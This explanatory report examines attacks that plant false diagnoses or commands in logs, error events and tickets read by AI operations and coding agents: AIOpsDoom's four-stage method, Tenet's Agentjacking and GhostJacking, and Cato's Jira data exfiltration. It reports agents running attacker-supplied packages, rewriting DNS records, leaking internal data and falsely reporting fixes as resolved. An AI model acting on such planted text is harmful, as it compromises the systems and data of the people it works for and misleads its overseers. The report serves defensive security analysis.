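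Pandey and Bhujang don't report a run without injected text, which would have shown how often GPT-4o mini missed these attacks anyway. The disguised text is a rough substitute. It never succeeded on any task, so the model's ordinary mistakes probably account for very little of the 68% or the 96%. Each rate has a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, which is small beside those figures but large enough to make some differences between defences uncertain.

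Results like these, from one older model, go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, based on earlier research, which predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time without a defence. In labelling, they never succeeded against the real model. Testing a single model also can't show how much models differ, which the LogJack benchmark examines.

The set-up differs from a working agent in other ways too. In the undefended condition, the logs arrived inside the user's message, so nothing marked them as tool output. The model also had no tools, so the experiment measures bad judgements, not whether an agent would take the further step of running a planted command.

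### How a summary misleads without a false label

Forged structure worked far better in summaries than in labels because a summary gives a model more ways to go wrong. A model labelling an attack fails only if it calls the attack benign, but a model summarising one can also fail by leaving out important details or understating them. For example, if a log shows a visitor trying to read the server's password file and getting an error, the model might write "The server received a request and returned an error." That is true, but it gives the engineer no reason to look further.

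Pandey and Bhujang counted explicit benign labels separately from successful attacks, and they recorded no such labels in undefended summaries with forged structure. They warn that software checking only for a benign label would miss nearly all of the failures. But the one summary they quote says that the traffic "has been classified as benign", which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero. The split between the two measures may therefore depend on how they scored the summaries, though omission is a danger either way.

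A summary can also report an alert but name the wrong machine. In the LevelBlue test with a failed Windows login, the model followed the injected text and named an unrelated payroll workstation, then recommended checking the false address for known malicious activity. The advice was sensible for the incident the model described, but an engineer who followed it would have investigated the wrong computer. This was a single demonstration on an unnamed model.

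## False diagnoses that lead an operations agent to a harmful repair

An outsider who can write into a company's logs might plant a command there, such as an instruction to run a program, which gives the agent a new task. The outsider can also plant false evidence, a wrong account of a fault that calls for the repair the outsider wants. This leaves the agent on the task its user set but supplies a wrong answer.

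Pasquini and colleagues call their version of this adversarial reward-hacking. The injected text contains a plausible but wrong explanation of a fault and a repair that seems to complete the agent's task but weakens the system. In their main example, the agent recommends downgrading to MySQL 5.5, an old version with a publicly documented security flaw, to solve a compatibility problem that doesn't exist.

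In reward hacking, an AI system scores well without doing the job. Pasquini's example in CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025) is a robot vacuum that is rewarded for the dust it collects, so it can drop the dust and collect it again. The robot finds that loophole itself, whereas in these attacks the attacker supplies the shortcut. The term "reward hacking" describes them only loosely, because a model that simply believed the log would behave the same way.

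### How AIOpsDoom works

AIOpsDoom is the tool that Pasquini and colleagues built to automate the attack. They released a preprint in August 2025, and the paper appeared at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, in 2026. Their attacker has no special access and doesn't know which agent or model the company uses. The company only needs a public website, telemetry that records something visitors send, and an operations agent that reads it. The attack has four stages:

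1. **Learn about the target.** The attacker examines the site from outside to find out what software it runs, then picks a harmful repair that would suit it, such as the MySQL downgrade. A language model writes an explanation linking the repair to the alert the attacker expects to cause.
2. **Cause errors that record the chosen text.** The tool finds places where the site accepts input and sends requests that will fail, with the injected text inside them. Applications tend to log failures in detail because engineers need the detail. In the example, a request for an unknown product leaves the advice about MySQL in the log.
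3. **Set off an alert.** A burst of failed requests exceeds a monitoring limit and starts the agent. The requests that carried the text are often enough to do this.
4. **Wait for the repair.** The agent reads the telemetry and recommends the downgrade. If a person or another agent carries it out, the attacker can exploit the flaw in the old version.

Unlike most intruders, this attacker benefits from setting off an alarm. Because they caused the errors, they know what the agent will have to explain and can write an explanation that fits. Where outsiders can open tickets, the attacker can report a broken page themselves, which gives them the most control over the timing and wording. If the agent runs on a schedule, the attacker leaves errors in the telemetry and waits for the next run.

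Pasquini and colleagues followed one attack through a simulated social network. The agent checked network and memory measurements first and fetched the web server's logs at its fifth step. One log entry contained, in place of a username, text attributing the errors to the server's encryption support and recommending adding a new software source and upgrading. The agent adopted both the diagnosis and the repair, and didn't treat the very odd username as a warning.

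### What the experiments measured

Pasquini and colleagues ran the trials in AIOpsLab, a benchmark in which operations agents manage realistic applications. They attacked three of these applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site. They tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash (which adds workflow supervision and can draw on past failures), each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to make the agent's repair add a malicious software source, downgrade a service to a vulnerable version, or weaken a setting, for example by switching health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections.

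Each of the 36 combinations was tested five times, and the attack succeeded in 162 of the 180 trials (90%). The table totals the trial results from the extended version of the paper by Pasquini and colleagues and shows how readily each application recorded the injected text.

| Application | Entries with injected text per 100 requests | Successes with GPT-4o | Successes with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
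| Social network | 75 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Online shop | 5.5 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Hotel booking | 22 | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The attack can succeed even when few requests are recorded. The shop application recorded the attacker's text about once in 18 requests, yet the attack succeeded there in 55 of 60 trials. In the hotel application, outsiders' text could reach only the traces, as part of a web address, where encoding replaces spaces and punctuation with codes. The attack still succeeded in 49 of 60 trials.

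Pasquini and colleagues' results are weak evidence that a more capable model better resists a false diagnosis it can read clearly. They conclude that more capable models are safer because the attack failed in 14 trials against GPT-4.1 and only 4 against GPT-4o. But seven of those ten extra failures came from the hotel application. In the other two applications, where the attacker's text arrived in readable form, the attack succeeded in 55 of 60 trials against GPT-4.1 and 58 of 60 against GPT-4o.

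A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's, so the 90% measures how often the agent recommended a bad repair, not how often a system was compromised. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the repairs matched. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

The set-up also helped the attacker, because the applications had no real fault. The agent only had to choose between the injected explanation and the true one, that somebody was sending bad requests. In a genuine outage, it would have other evidence to consider, and these trials can't show how much difference that would make.

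Two smaller tests used Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had best resisted the attack. When the agent inspected the system without an alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials. When failed logins, rather than missing pages, triggered the alert, it succeeded in all 10.

Planted commands were much less effective. The researchers put each of ten stock phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, in front of the harmful repair. They tried each phrase three times on the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o, the easiest target, and none worked. In 54% of these runs the agent recognised the telemetry as malicious and proposed countermeasures.

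The contrast between 90% and zero is between tailored text and off-the-shelf phrases, some of which asked for help with a novel or a role-playing game. A better-disguised command might have worked. The successful texts also recommended a repair, which is close to a command. Pasquini and colleagues don't report a trial with the false explanation alone, so it isn't clear how much the explanation contributed.

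Pasquini and colleagues also ran three injection classifiers on every line the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the injected text, and DataSentinel, a research system, flagged 15%. None raised a false alarm. The researchers offer two reasons for the misses. The classifiers are meant to detect text that replaces the model's task, but the injected text stays on the task. The classifiers were also trained mainly on ordinary prose, which looks quite different from a log.

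Koetzle and Pasquini write in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents* that the attacks "worked against" the first two products 100% of the time. That figure shows only that the classifiers missed all of the text, and an agent can still ignore text that a classifier misses.

### Evidence from newer models

The experiments used versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, which are now old. Later papers often cite the result without retesting it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, uses it to show that an adversary can write to telemetry. Other work has tested parts of the attack on newer systems.

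*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) inserted command-like strings in security records that models were classifying as real or false alarms. In the harsher condition, with a string in every writable field of the attack's own events, Gemini 4 never closed a case because of the text and sometimes rated the case as more serious. A smaller model, flash-lite, closed one case because of it. The paper calls such fixed strings a weak test, and they resemble the stock phrases that failed against GPT-4o, so the result provides little evidence about false diagnoses.

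Attacks that disguise data have remained more effective. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote text that imitates the punctuation between fields. A model can mistake part of a stranger's comment for trusted information, such as the name of the comment's author. In one demonstration, a comment on a software project appeared to come from a maintainer, and coding agents including Claude Code and Codex ran the command it contained.

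Against the strongest agent defences tested, planted commands succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while disguised data succeeded up to 50% of the time. Disguising data is a related attack that forges the source of information rather than the cause of a fault, but the results show a similar gap between commands and false information on more recent systems.

*LogJack* (2026) resembles AIOpsDoom more closely. Some of its injected text looks like an incident report, with a root cause and a repair attributed to the company's own runbook. Its agents can also issue commands, which the test software intercepts, so it measures whether they try to carry out a repair, a step beyond recommending one.

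### How AIOpsShield removes outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which replaces text from outsiders before the agent reads it. It relies on telemetry having a predictable structure. If an application always logs a failed login in the same form, software can find the username without judging whether it looks malicious.

The defender prepares it before the agent goes to work:

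1. AIOpsShield lists the places where the application accepts input, using the same tool as the attack. The defender can add any that it missed.
2. It sends failing requests that contain a unique marker word instead of injected text.
3. It searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including encoded copies. Wherever the marker turns up, an outsider can write.
4. For each kind of entry it finds, it makes a template that separates the fixed parts from the variable ones and labels the field that held the marker as untrusted. A language model writes the templates for loosely structured logs, and the software checks them against sample entries.

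Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each piece of telemetry with the templates. When an entry matches a template, AIOpsShield replaces the untrusted value with a neutral placeholder, such as "User#12", and passes the entry to the agent. The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 failures. Engineers can still read the original logs.

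None of the repeated attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield in place. This is a good result, but the test was easy. The attack and the defence used the same tool to find writable fields, so the attacker had little chance of reaching a field the defender had missed. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders still have the advantage because they can read the application's source code. That seems right for a company that does the preparation thoroughly.

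To test whether AIOpsShield impairs normal work, Flash with GPT-4.1 attempted twelve diagnostic and repair tasks with no attack under way, three times each with AIOpsShield and three times without. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with it and 18 of 36 without. The difference is negligible, but the test had little chance of showing a larger one, because the agent failed five of the twelve tasks every time in both conditions. The tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and the agent can diagnose and repair both without knowing what a customer typed.

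Application bugs, however, can be harder to diagnose without the user's input. In the earlier example of the failed checkout, AIOpsShield would have replaced the words "two dozen" with a placeholder. A coding agent could still have seen that the quantity wasn't a number, but not what customers were typing. AIOpsShield is therefore likely to hinder diagnosis more in an error tracker than these results suggest.

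AIOpsShield can also fail to block an attack. It leaves an entry unchanged if no template matches it, so an attacker can still use a field that was missed during preparation, and possibly one added by a later software update. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that some telemetry may have no structure a template can capture, and that the generated templates may contain errors, so they recommend checking the templates by hand. The defence doesn't cover attacks from other sources, such as a malicious tool. Support tickets are even harder to protect, because the outsider's text is the reason the ticket exists, and replacing it with a placeholder would leave the agent with nothing to work on.

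### When a person has to approve the repair

Many companies let an agent propose repairs but require a person to approve them. Pasquini and colleagues designed their injected text with this person in mind, choosing repairs that look common and valid. The downgrade succeeded in 93% of trials, compared with 88% for each of the other repairs, probably because engineers often respond to incidents by returning to an earlier version. That familiarity could also reassure an approver. The researchers didn't test any engineers, so their results don't show how often people would approve these repairs.

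The approver may be in a worse position than the agent to notice something wrong. In the social-network run, the log entry had advice where a username should be, which would make most engineers suspicious. In its report, the agent presented the same advice as its own finding and added the exact version of the web server, which the injected text hadn't mentioned. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such details make a false diagnosis more credible because they aren't publicly available. The example doesn't quite support the claim that the details aren't public, since the text they wrote for the failed-login test already contained that version number. Even so, a correct detail makes the agent appear to have investigated.

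An approval step does reliably stop an agent from acting on its own. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an agent that advises electricity grid operators. In 70 adversarial runs, it never took an action with outside effects without someone's approval. The remaining risk was mostly that the agent would mislead the operators during analysis. To make errors easier to catch, the system shows each value with its label, its time and the tool that supplied it.

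In the MySQL example, the approver would also need to know who could have written the evidence. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that interfaces record which field each piece of text came from, and that a model cite the fields behind any judgement that an event is harmless. If an approval screen showed the fields behind a proposed repair, the approver would see that all the evidence for the downgrade came from a visitor's request.

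Otherwise, the engineer has to look for evidence elsewhere, for example by checking whether the database changed before the errors began. Some repairs are suspicious even when the diagnosis looks good. An engineer can look up the known flaws in MySQL 5.5 without working out what caused the errors, and can ask why a fix requires software from an unfamiliar source.

Checking after the repair is less useful. Engineers usually treat an incident as over when the alert clears, but in this attack the outsider causes the errors. If the outsider stops sending bad requests once the downgrade is complete, the repair will appear to have worked.

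In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini recommended human confirmation for high-stakes operations and limits on what the agent can do. Confirmation is useful, but an approver who sees only the agent's report is checking an explanation that the attacker wrote to pass that check.

### Whether false evidence counts as prompt injection

The extended paper by Pasquini and colleagues distinguishes the attack from prompt injection, which they say makes a model abandon its intended task. In the interview, however, Pasquini called the attack "a tailored form of indirect prompt injection". *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists it under attacks that manipulate an agent's planning and reasoning.

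Choi and colleagues make this distinction more precisely. Let I be the agent's instructions, T the data it can trust, U the data outsiders can write, and A the text an attacker adds to U. ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output in both cases.

- Planted command: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)
- Planted data: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

Choi and colleagues count both planted commands and planted data as indirect prompt injection. The model treats a planted command as part of its instructions, and planted data as information from a trusted source. AIOpsDoom combines elements of both, because the agent accepts a visitor's explanation as though the system had reported it and then follows the visitor's recommendation.

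The best reason to distinguish false evidence from injected instructions is that false evidence can fool people too. An engineer who acts on a forged report has been deceived but has not confused data with instructions. Similarly, a model could separate data from instructions perfectly and still recommend the wrong repair. However, AIOpsDoom clearly fits the broad definition of indirect prompt injection, since the planted text makes the model serve the attacker's aim.

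The broader definition is more useful to a company choosing defences, as long as the company remembers that this definition covers both kinds of attack. A product that stops prompt injection in the narrow sense might catch every order to ignore previous instructions but miss the advice about MySQL.

Some false evidence contains no persuasive text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have run successfully. An attacker submits false failure reports for a sound library and false success reports for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious library. An injection classifier would find no suspicious sentence in those records, and AIOpsShield would find no text to replace. The paper suggests checking whether a single source accounts for an unusual share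 of the reports.

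## Fake error reports and poisoned logs that made agents act

Pasquini and colleagues counted an attack as a success once the agent recommended the attacker's repair. In two disclosures in 2026, Tenet Security got agents to carry out the attacker's instructions themselves, either by running a program the attacker supplied or by changing the record browsers use to find a website. In both, Tenet tested whether an agent would mistake an outsider's text for a monitoring service's own advice when that service returned it.

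Nearly all the figures below come from Tenet Security, which sells a platform for monitoring and protecting AI agents. Its founders, Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran, specialise in finding ways to attack systems and worked on Cisco's AI Defense, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Tenet therefore knows the subject well, but it also benefits if the danger alarms potential customers. It launched commercially on June 17, eight days after the date on its first disclosure.

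### An error event that posed as Sentry's advice

Tenet calls the first attack Agentjacking. Its paper *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains that the attacker needs only the target's DSN and can use it to report a failure that never happened.

Sentry's MCP server gives the agent the event as Markdown text, which marks headings and code blocks with ordinary punctuation. Tenet put its own Markdown into the event's error message and the names of some accompanying details. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the result looked identical to Sentry's own template. It included a fake "Resolution" section with a command to run.

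Developers normally choose the names of these details, and visitors influence only the values. A filter that cleaned only the values would have missed the injected text in the names.

The rest of the attack depends on a routine request from a developer, who asks the agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetches them, reads the fake resolution and runs the command through its separate command-line access, with all the permissions of the developer who started it. Sentry's server only returns text and does not run the command.

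Tenet's command used npx, a standard tool that downloads a JavaScript package from a public registry and runs it. Developers often use npx for legitimate work, so the request looked ordinary. The package belonged to Tenet and confirmed that the code had run. With a malicious package, an attacker could have stolen cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other secrets on the developer's machine.

Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) reports that the technique worked with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. The pipelines are a particular concern because agents there may run unsupervised.

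The Next Web and Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, both reported that the agents ran the code even when their standing instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. That instruction leaves the agent to work out which data is untrusted. The forged event came from a service the developer had chosen to connect, followed that service's usual layout, and contained nothing to show that a stranger had written it.

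Tenet calls the attack "invisible to every security control" because every step is authorised. The DSN permits anyone to submit events, the agent has permission to read them, and the developer's account has permission to run npx. This explains why a firewall or a check for stolen passwords would not detect the attack, but "every" is an exaggeration. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet's own free tool requires a person to approve any command and blocks outgoing network connections by default. Either measure could interrupt the attack.

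It is also unclear whether developers approved the commands in Tenet's tests. Tenet says the attack requires "no user interaction beyond the developer's normal workflow", but for some developers that workflow includes approving commands. If the developers in the tests approved the commands without reading them, human review failed as well as the model.

### What the June figures count

Tenet reported 2,388 exposed organisations, more than 100 agents that acted on its events, and a success rate of 85%. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the attack would succeed against 85% of the 2,388 organisations.

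Tenet counted 2,388 organisations with valid DSNs that it could have used to submit forged events. Any organisation whose public website reports browser errors to Sentry could be among them. An organisation is at risk from Agentjacking only if someone there also connects an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands. Tenet's count doesn't show how many organisations meet that condition.

The figure of more than 100 is a count of successes. Calculating a success rate also requires the number of organisations that received a forged event, which neither Tenet's summary nor the reports in Infosecurity Magazine, Hackread and The Next Web give. If Tenet sent events to all 2,388 organisations, agents at about 4% of them ran the code. If it sent them only to 120 organisations it knew were using agents, the share would be over 80%.

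Sources disagree about what the 85% measures. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as the success rate across popular coding agents. Callahan, in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*, describes it as the rate across the 100-plus organisations, while a blog post by Pinggy, another software vendor, applies it to runs in which the agent was told to distrust tool output.

The first reading, that the 85% is a laboratory figure, is the most plausible because Tenet would have had trouble measuring a success rate at companies that weren't working with it. Tenet could find out when the package ran, but when it didn't, Tenet couldn't tell whether an agent had refused the command or nobody had asked an agent to look at the event. In its own test environment it could see both outcomes. The figure's precision is also unknown, since 17 successes in 20 trials would give the same percentage as 850 in 1,000.

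Accounts also differ on whether the 100-plus organisations took part willingly. Tenet refers to "controlled testing", and TechSpective (2026) also calls it a controlled test in its August introduction to an interview with Tenet's chief executive. But Infosecurity Magazine refers to "real-world targets", and CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes the tests as compromising several Fortune 500 companies.

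Both descriptions could be accurate, because "controlled" may mean that Tenet controlled the package and made it harmless, without implying that the companies had agreed to anything. Hackread uses the word this way when it reports that AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's "controlled validation code".

Tenet's summary doesn't mention whether the organisations agreed to the test. The company hadn't launched yet, and it would be surprising if such a young start-up had recruited more than 100 organisations, including one worth about $250 billion. Tenet also presents the research as showing how easily attackers can hijack agents "in the wild". Many of the organisations therefore probably hadn't agreed in advance, but this is an inference. Tenet could settle the question by publishing how it chose them.

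If the organisations didn't know about the test, the result is better evidence of everyday risk, because their agents were doing ordinary work with their developers' usual settings. But Tenet would also have run code on other people's computers without their permission, which is hard to justify even if the code was harmless.

### Sentry's response

Tenet reported the attack to Sentry on June 3. Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day, according to Hyrax, but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter to block the specific text Tenet had used. All of this comes from Tenet's account and coverage based on it. Sentry doesn't appear to have published its own statement.

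Sentry's reported position is narrower than the quoted phrase, which sounds like an admission that the company can't protect its customers. According to HEAL Security, which republished an account of the research, Sentry considers the flaw impossible to defend against at the point of intake, where events enter its system. It pointed instead to middleware, the software that model vendors place around their models to catch injected text.

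Sentry is probably right about filtering at intake. Genuine error messages can also recommend installing a package, so a filter strict enough to remove all such advice would make the error tracker less useful. The filter Sentry added is too narrow to help much because an attacker can reword the text.

But Sentry also handles the event on its way out, when its MCP server composes the text that the agent reads. Tenet's forgery relied on the injected text resembling the server's own layout. Sentry could neutralise Markdown inside events, or clearly mark which words came from the sender. Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that marking would stop only some attacks, but it would still make a stranger's "Resolution" harder to pass off as advice from Sentry.

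Sentry's *Security*, the security notes for the MCP server, focuses on input to the server's tools in a copy from February 2026. It warns that tools accepting user input are vulnerable to prompt injection, and its measures include checks on the parameters and web addresses that the server receives. These checks can prevent an agent from sending a malformed or misdirected request, but they don't help when the request is fine and the injected text is in the reply. The coverage of Tenet's research mentions the content filter but no later change to how the server returns events.

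### A blocked request that redirected a website

Tenet presented its second set of attacks, called GhostJacking, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas on August 9. According to Callahan, the talk's title began "Your WAF Blocked Us, That Was The Exploit". A WAF, or web application firewall, inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of all web traffic, provides one to customers.

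In the Cloudflare attack, the outsider puts injected text in a request's user-agent line and deliberately makes the rest of the request suspicious enough for the firewall to block it. Cloudflare logs the blocked request, including the exact text of the user agent, much as Windows recorded the failed logins in LevelBlue's tests.

Tenet disguised the text as a security scanner's report of a fault in the site's DNS settings, which match its domain name to a server's address. When someone asked a Cursor agent to review the blocked request, the agent accepted the finding and tried to fix the fault. It changed the site's A record, which holds the server's address, and added a CNAME record, which points one name to another. According to SC Media, the changes would let an attacker reroute the site's traffic and email.

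The agent then reported the problem as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. An engineer who relied on that report would have no reason to check the DNS records, and visitors could keep reaching the attacker's server long after the agent's session ended.

This attack resembles AIOpsDoom more than Agentjacking, because the injected text supplies a false diagnosis and a matching repair. Unlike in Pasquini and colleagues' trials, the agent had the tools to make the repair. One MCP connection let it read Cloudflare's logs, and another let it change Cloudflare's settings. With the first connection alone, the agent could only have given bad advice.

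Tenet said the attack also worked "9 times out of 10" against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. If Tenet ran ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%. Even 60% is far too high for an agent that controls a company's domain, but the result doesn't establish that this attack works better than Agentjacking, whose success rate was 85%.

Tenet also found at least 48 organisations, six of them in the Fortune 500, with what SC Media calls a "potentially susceptible" Cloudflare MCP setup. This figure is more informative than the 2,388 because it reflects how companies connect their agents as well as whether outsiders can write to their logs. Neither figure measures how many companies would have let an agent change their DNS settings unsupervised.

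SecurityWeek notes that nearly half of Fortune 500 companies use Cloudflare and nearly half use Datadog. These figures measure how widely the products are used, not how many companies are vulnerable.

### A fake diagnostic in Datadog

The Datadog attack is similar to Agentjacking but uses a client token instead of a DSN. Tenet used a token to add a log entry that looked like an urgent diagnostic alert and contained a fake error and a fake fix. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, the agent read the entry and ran the command given there as the fix. The command used npx to fetch a malicious package, and the attack stole secrets and cloud credentials from the engineer's environment.

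In the Datadog attack, Tenet demonstrated the theft of secrets as well as code execution. Coverage of Agentjacking mostly describes such theft as something an attacker could achieve by replacing Tenet's harmless package. SC Media and SecurityWeek give no success rate for the Datadog attack, so we know that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 could act on a poisoned entry, but not how often it would.

Tenet found more than 2,700 client tokens on the public internet. Finding thousands is unsurprising because client tokens, like DSNs, are visible by design, although SC Media describes these as leaked. A company can have several tokens, so the figure isn't a count of organisations.

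Datadog warns about such text in the documentation for its MCP server. That warning reaches the person who sets up the connection, but the agent still receives the forged entry as an ordinary log line.

### Seer passes on the fake fix

In the Sentry part of GhostJacking, the injected text went through a second AI system before reaching the coding agent. Tenet submitted a forged event with a fake fix, and Cursor requested an analysis from Seer, Sentry's agent. Seer read the event and returned the fake fix as part of its own findings. Cursor acted on the analysis and ran the malicious package.

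SC Media reports that Tenet calls this "agent-to-agent lateral movement". In computer security, lateral movement normally means that an intruder who has broken into one machine uses it to reach others. Here, nobody broke into Seer. It read an event and explained the failure as usual, but it repeated the attacker's explanation.

Seer's involvement makes the attack harder for the coding agent to detect. In the June attack, the "Resolution" was inside an error event, and a careful agent could have questioned why an error message contained a package recommendation. In the August version, the recommendation came from Seer, Sentry's analysis tool. Seer is meant to recommend fixes, so a coding agent would have no reason to consult it if it distrusted every recommendation.

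Seer may also reword the fix, so a filter that searches Seer's answer for the attacker's original string might find nothing. Pandey and Bhujang recommend recording the source of each claim, which would show that the package in the fix appeared only in an event from an unknown sender.

Tenet's test included the second agent that Pandey and Bhujang's experiment with summaries lacked. It shows that the attack can work, but the coverage doesn't report how often Seer adopted the fake fix or how often the coding agent followed it.

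### Rehearsing an attack with another AI

Tenet found a way to improve an attack's wording without watching the target company's agent respond. It had one AI session devise an attack on another. Tenet says each refusal revealed wording that the second session would accept. The first session revised the text until the second carried out the attack.

Tenet describes this as a "controlled lab test" with the memory feature off, so that neither session knew about the other. The attacker didn't need access to anyone else's agent. Because many companies use the same few coding agents, a criminal could develop an attack on their own copy and send only the finished version to a target. The attack might still fail there, because the target's settings and conversation would differ from the criminal's own.

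### Laboratory tests, outside organisations and criminal use

PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported GhostJacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests. PointGuard AI sells AI security products, so it had little reason to understate the threat. Neither SC Media's nor SecurityWeek's account contradicts this description. Tenet considered the 48 organisations' setups susceptible, but neither outlet reports that Tenet changed their DNS records.

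Tenet tested Agentjacking in its own environment and also reported that agents at outside organisations ran its package. Those executions are the strongest evidence in either disclosure that the attack works outside a laboratory, although Tenet is the only public source for them. They don't show that anyone has used the technique to commit a crime.

Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, claimed "active exploitation" through June 21, but acknowledged on the same page that its supporting sources did not resolve and rated the story as single-source. It also noted that nobody had independently reproduced Tenet's 85% figure, though it judged the attack technically plausible. The site named no victim, and its claim shouldn't count as evidence of criminal use.

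Tenet's testing may explain the confusion. Hackread says Tenet's validation period ended on June 17, and a reader who learned that agents at more than 100 companies had run an outsider's code could easily assume that criminals were responsible. The lack of confirmed cases doesn't prove there have been none, especially since a victim might find only an npx command run by a developer's own agent.

Before the August talk, Tenet reported the three monitoring attacks to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. It told SC Media that by then "everything was reported, and where fixable, fixed", but that the platforms acknowledge they can't fix this kind of vulnerability on their side. This is Tenet's account of the three companies' positions, and it supports the case for a product that watches the agent instead.

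Tenet also found a separate flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop. A poisoned document could get data out of the application's sandbox, the restricted environment that should have contained it, because a network check accepted an access token that the attacker had brought from elsewhere. The check should have rejected the token, so a programmer could correct it, and Anthropic fixed the flaw before the talk. In the monitoring attacks, by contrast, Cloudflare accurately recorded a blocked request, and Datadog and Sentry accepted events sent with keys that they had issued for that purpose.

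## Outsiders' tickets read with an employee's access

Tenet's forged error events were dangerous because a developer's agent could run commands on a machine that the attacker couldn't reach. A ticket gives an outsider a similar opportunity, because the employee who handles it and the employee's agent can usually see much more than the sender can.

### The confused deputy

David C applied the term "confused deputy" to a model that uses its privileges for someone who has fewer. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. In Agent Communications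 Vault's summary, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, one customer named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The compiler had permission to change the file, though the customer did not, and it overwrote the bills.

Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) explain why making the compiler check the file name doesn't work well as a remedy. Some users may have good reasons to write to that directory, the billing file may not be the only sensitive one there, and controlling access isn't the compiler's job. The slides quote Hardy's diagnosis that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the compiler's own licence to write to the directory.

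A customer who writes a ticket can't read other customers' tickets, but the employee who answers it can read them all. When the employee asks an agent to deal with the ticket, the agent works with the employee's access, and the customer's text may contain instructions about what to look up. Every permission check then passes because the employee is allowed to read those records, and nothing in the check shows that the customer chose them.

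Unlike the compiler, an agent can refuse injected instructions, so the attack is less certain to succeed. But the company is then relying on the model's judgement to protect records that its permission system was supposed to protect.

### A ticket that returned internal data

Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, demonstrated this in June 2025 with Jira Service Management, the version of Jira that companies use as a service desk. They worked for Cato Networks, a security company. Atlassian, which makes Jira, had launched its MCP server only the month before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* (2025). The attack had four steps:

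1. An outsider submits a ticket containing injected text.
2. A support engineer asks an agent to process the ticket. The agent uses Claude Sonnet and reaches Jira through Atlassian's MCP server, with the engineer's permissions.
3. The model follows the injected text and fetches internal data that the outsider isn't allowed to see.
4. The agent writes the data into the ticket, where the outsider reads it.

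The outsider never connects to the MCP server. The last step doesn't require an unfamiliar website or unusual network traffic, because support staff routinely reply to customers in their tickets.

Waizel and colleagues don't report how many times they tried the attack or how often it worked, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work. They also found many public service portals through a web search and called them potential targets. As with the DSNs that Tenet counted, a portal is at risk only if an employee's agent reads its tickets and can write to them.

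Neither Cato's account nor Infosecurity Magazine's report includes a response from Atlassian. In his post on the Cato demonstration, Willison wrote that he couldn't tell whether the company had made a fix and wasn't sure what it could fix. He recommended that a person confirm any reply an attacker could see before the server posted it. That would have stopped the fourth step, but it would also have removed one of the main conveniences of having an agent on a service desk.

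### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a software developer who helped to coin the term "prompt injection", had described the general pattern three days before Cato published. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

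An agent can send data out in an email, a web request or the address of an image it displays to the user. In Cato's demonstration, a single MCP server provided all three conditions because it could read internal records, read outsiders' tickets and post replies.

Theft requires all three conditions almost by definition, since the attacker needs something to steal, a way to instruct the agent and a way to receive the result. Even then the attack can fail, because the model may refuse. Willison advises removing one of the three conditions rather than relying on a refusal. He considers the attacker's way to receive the result the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful.

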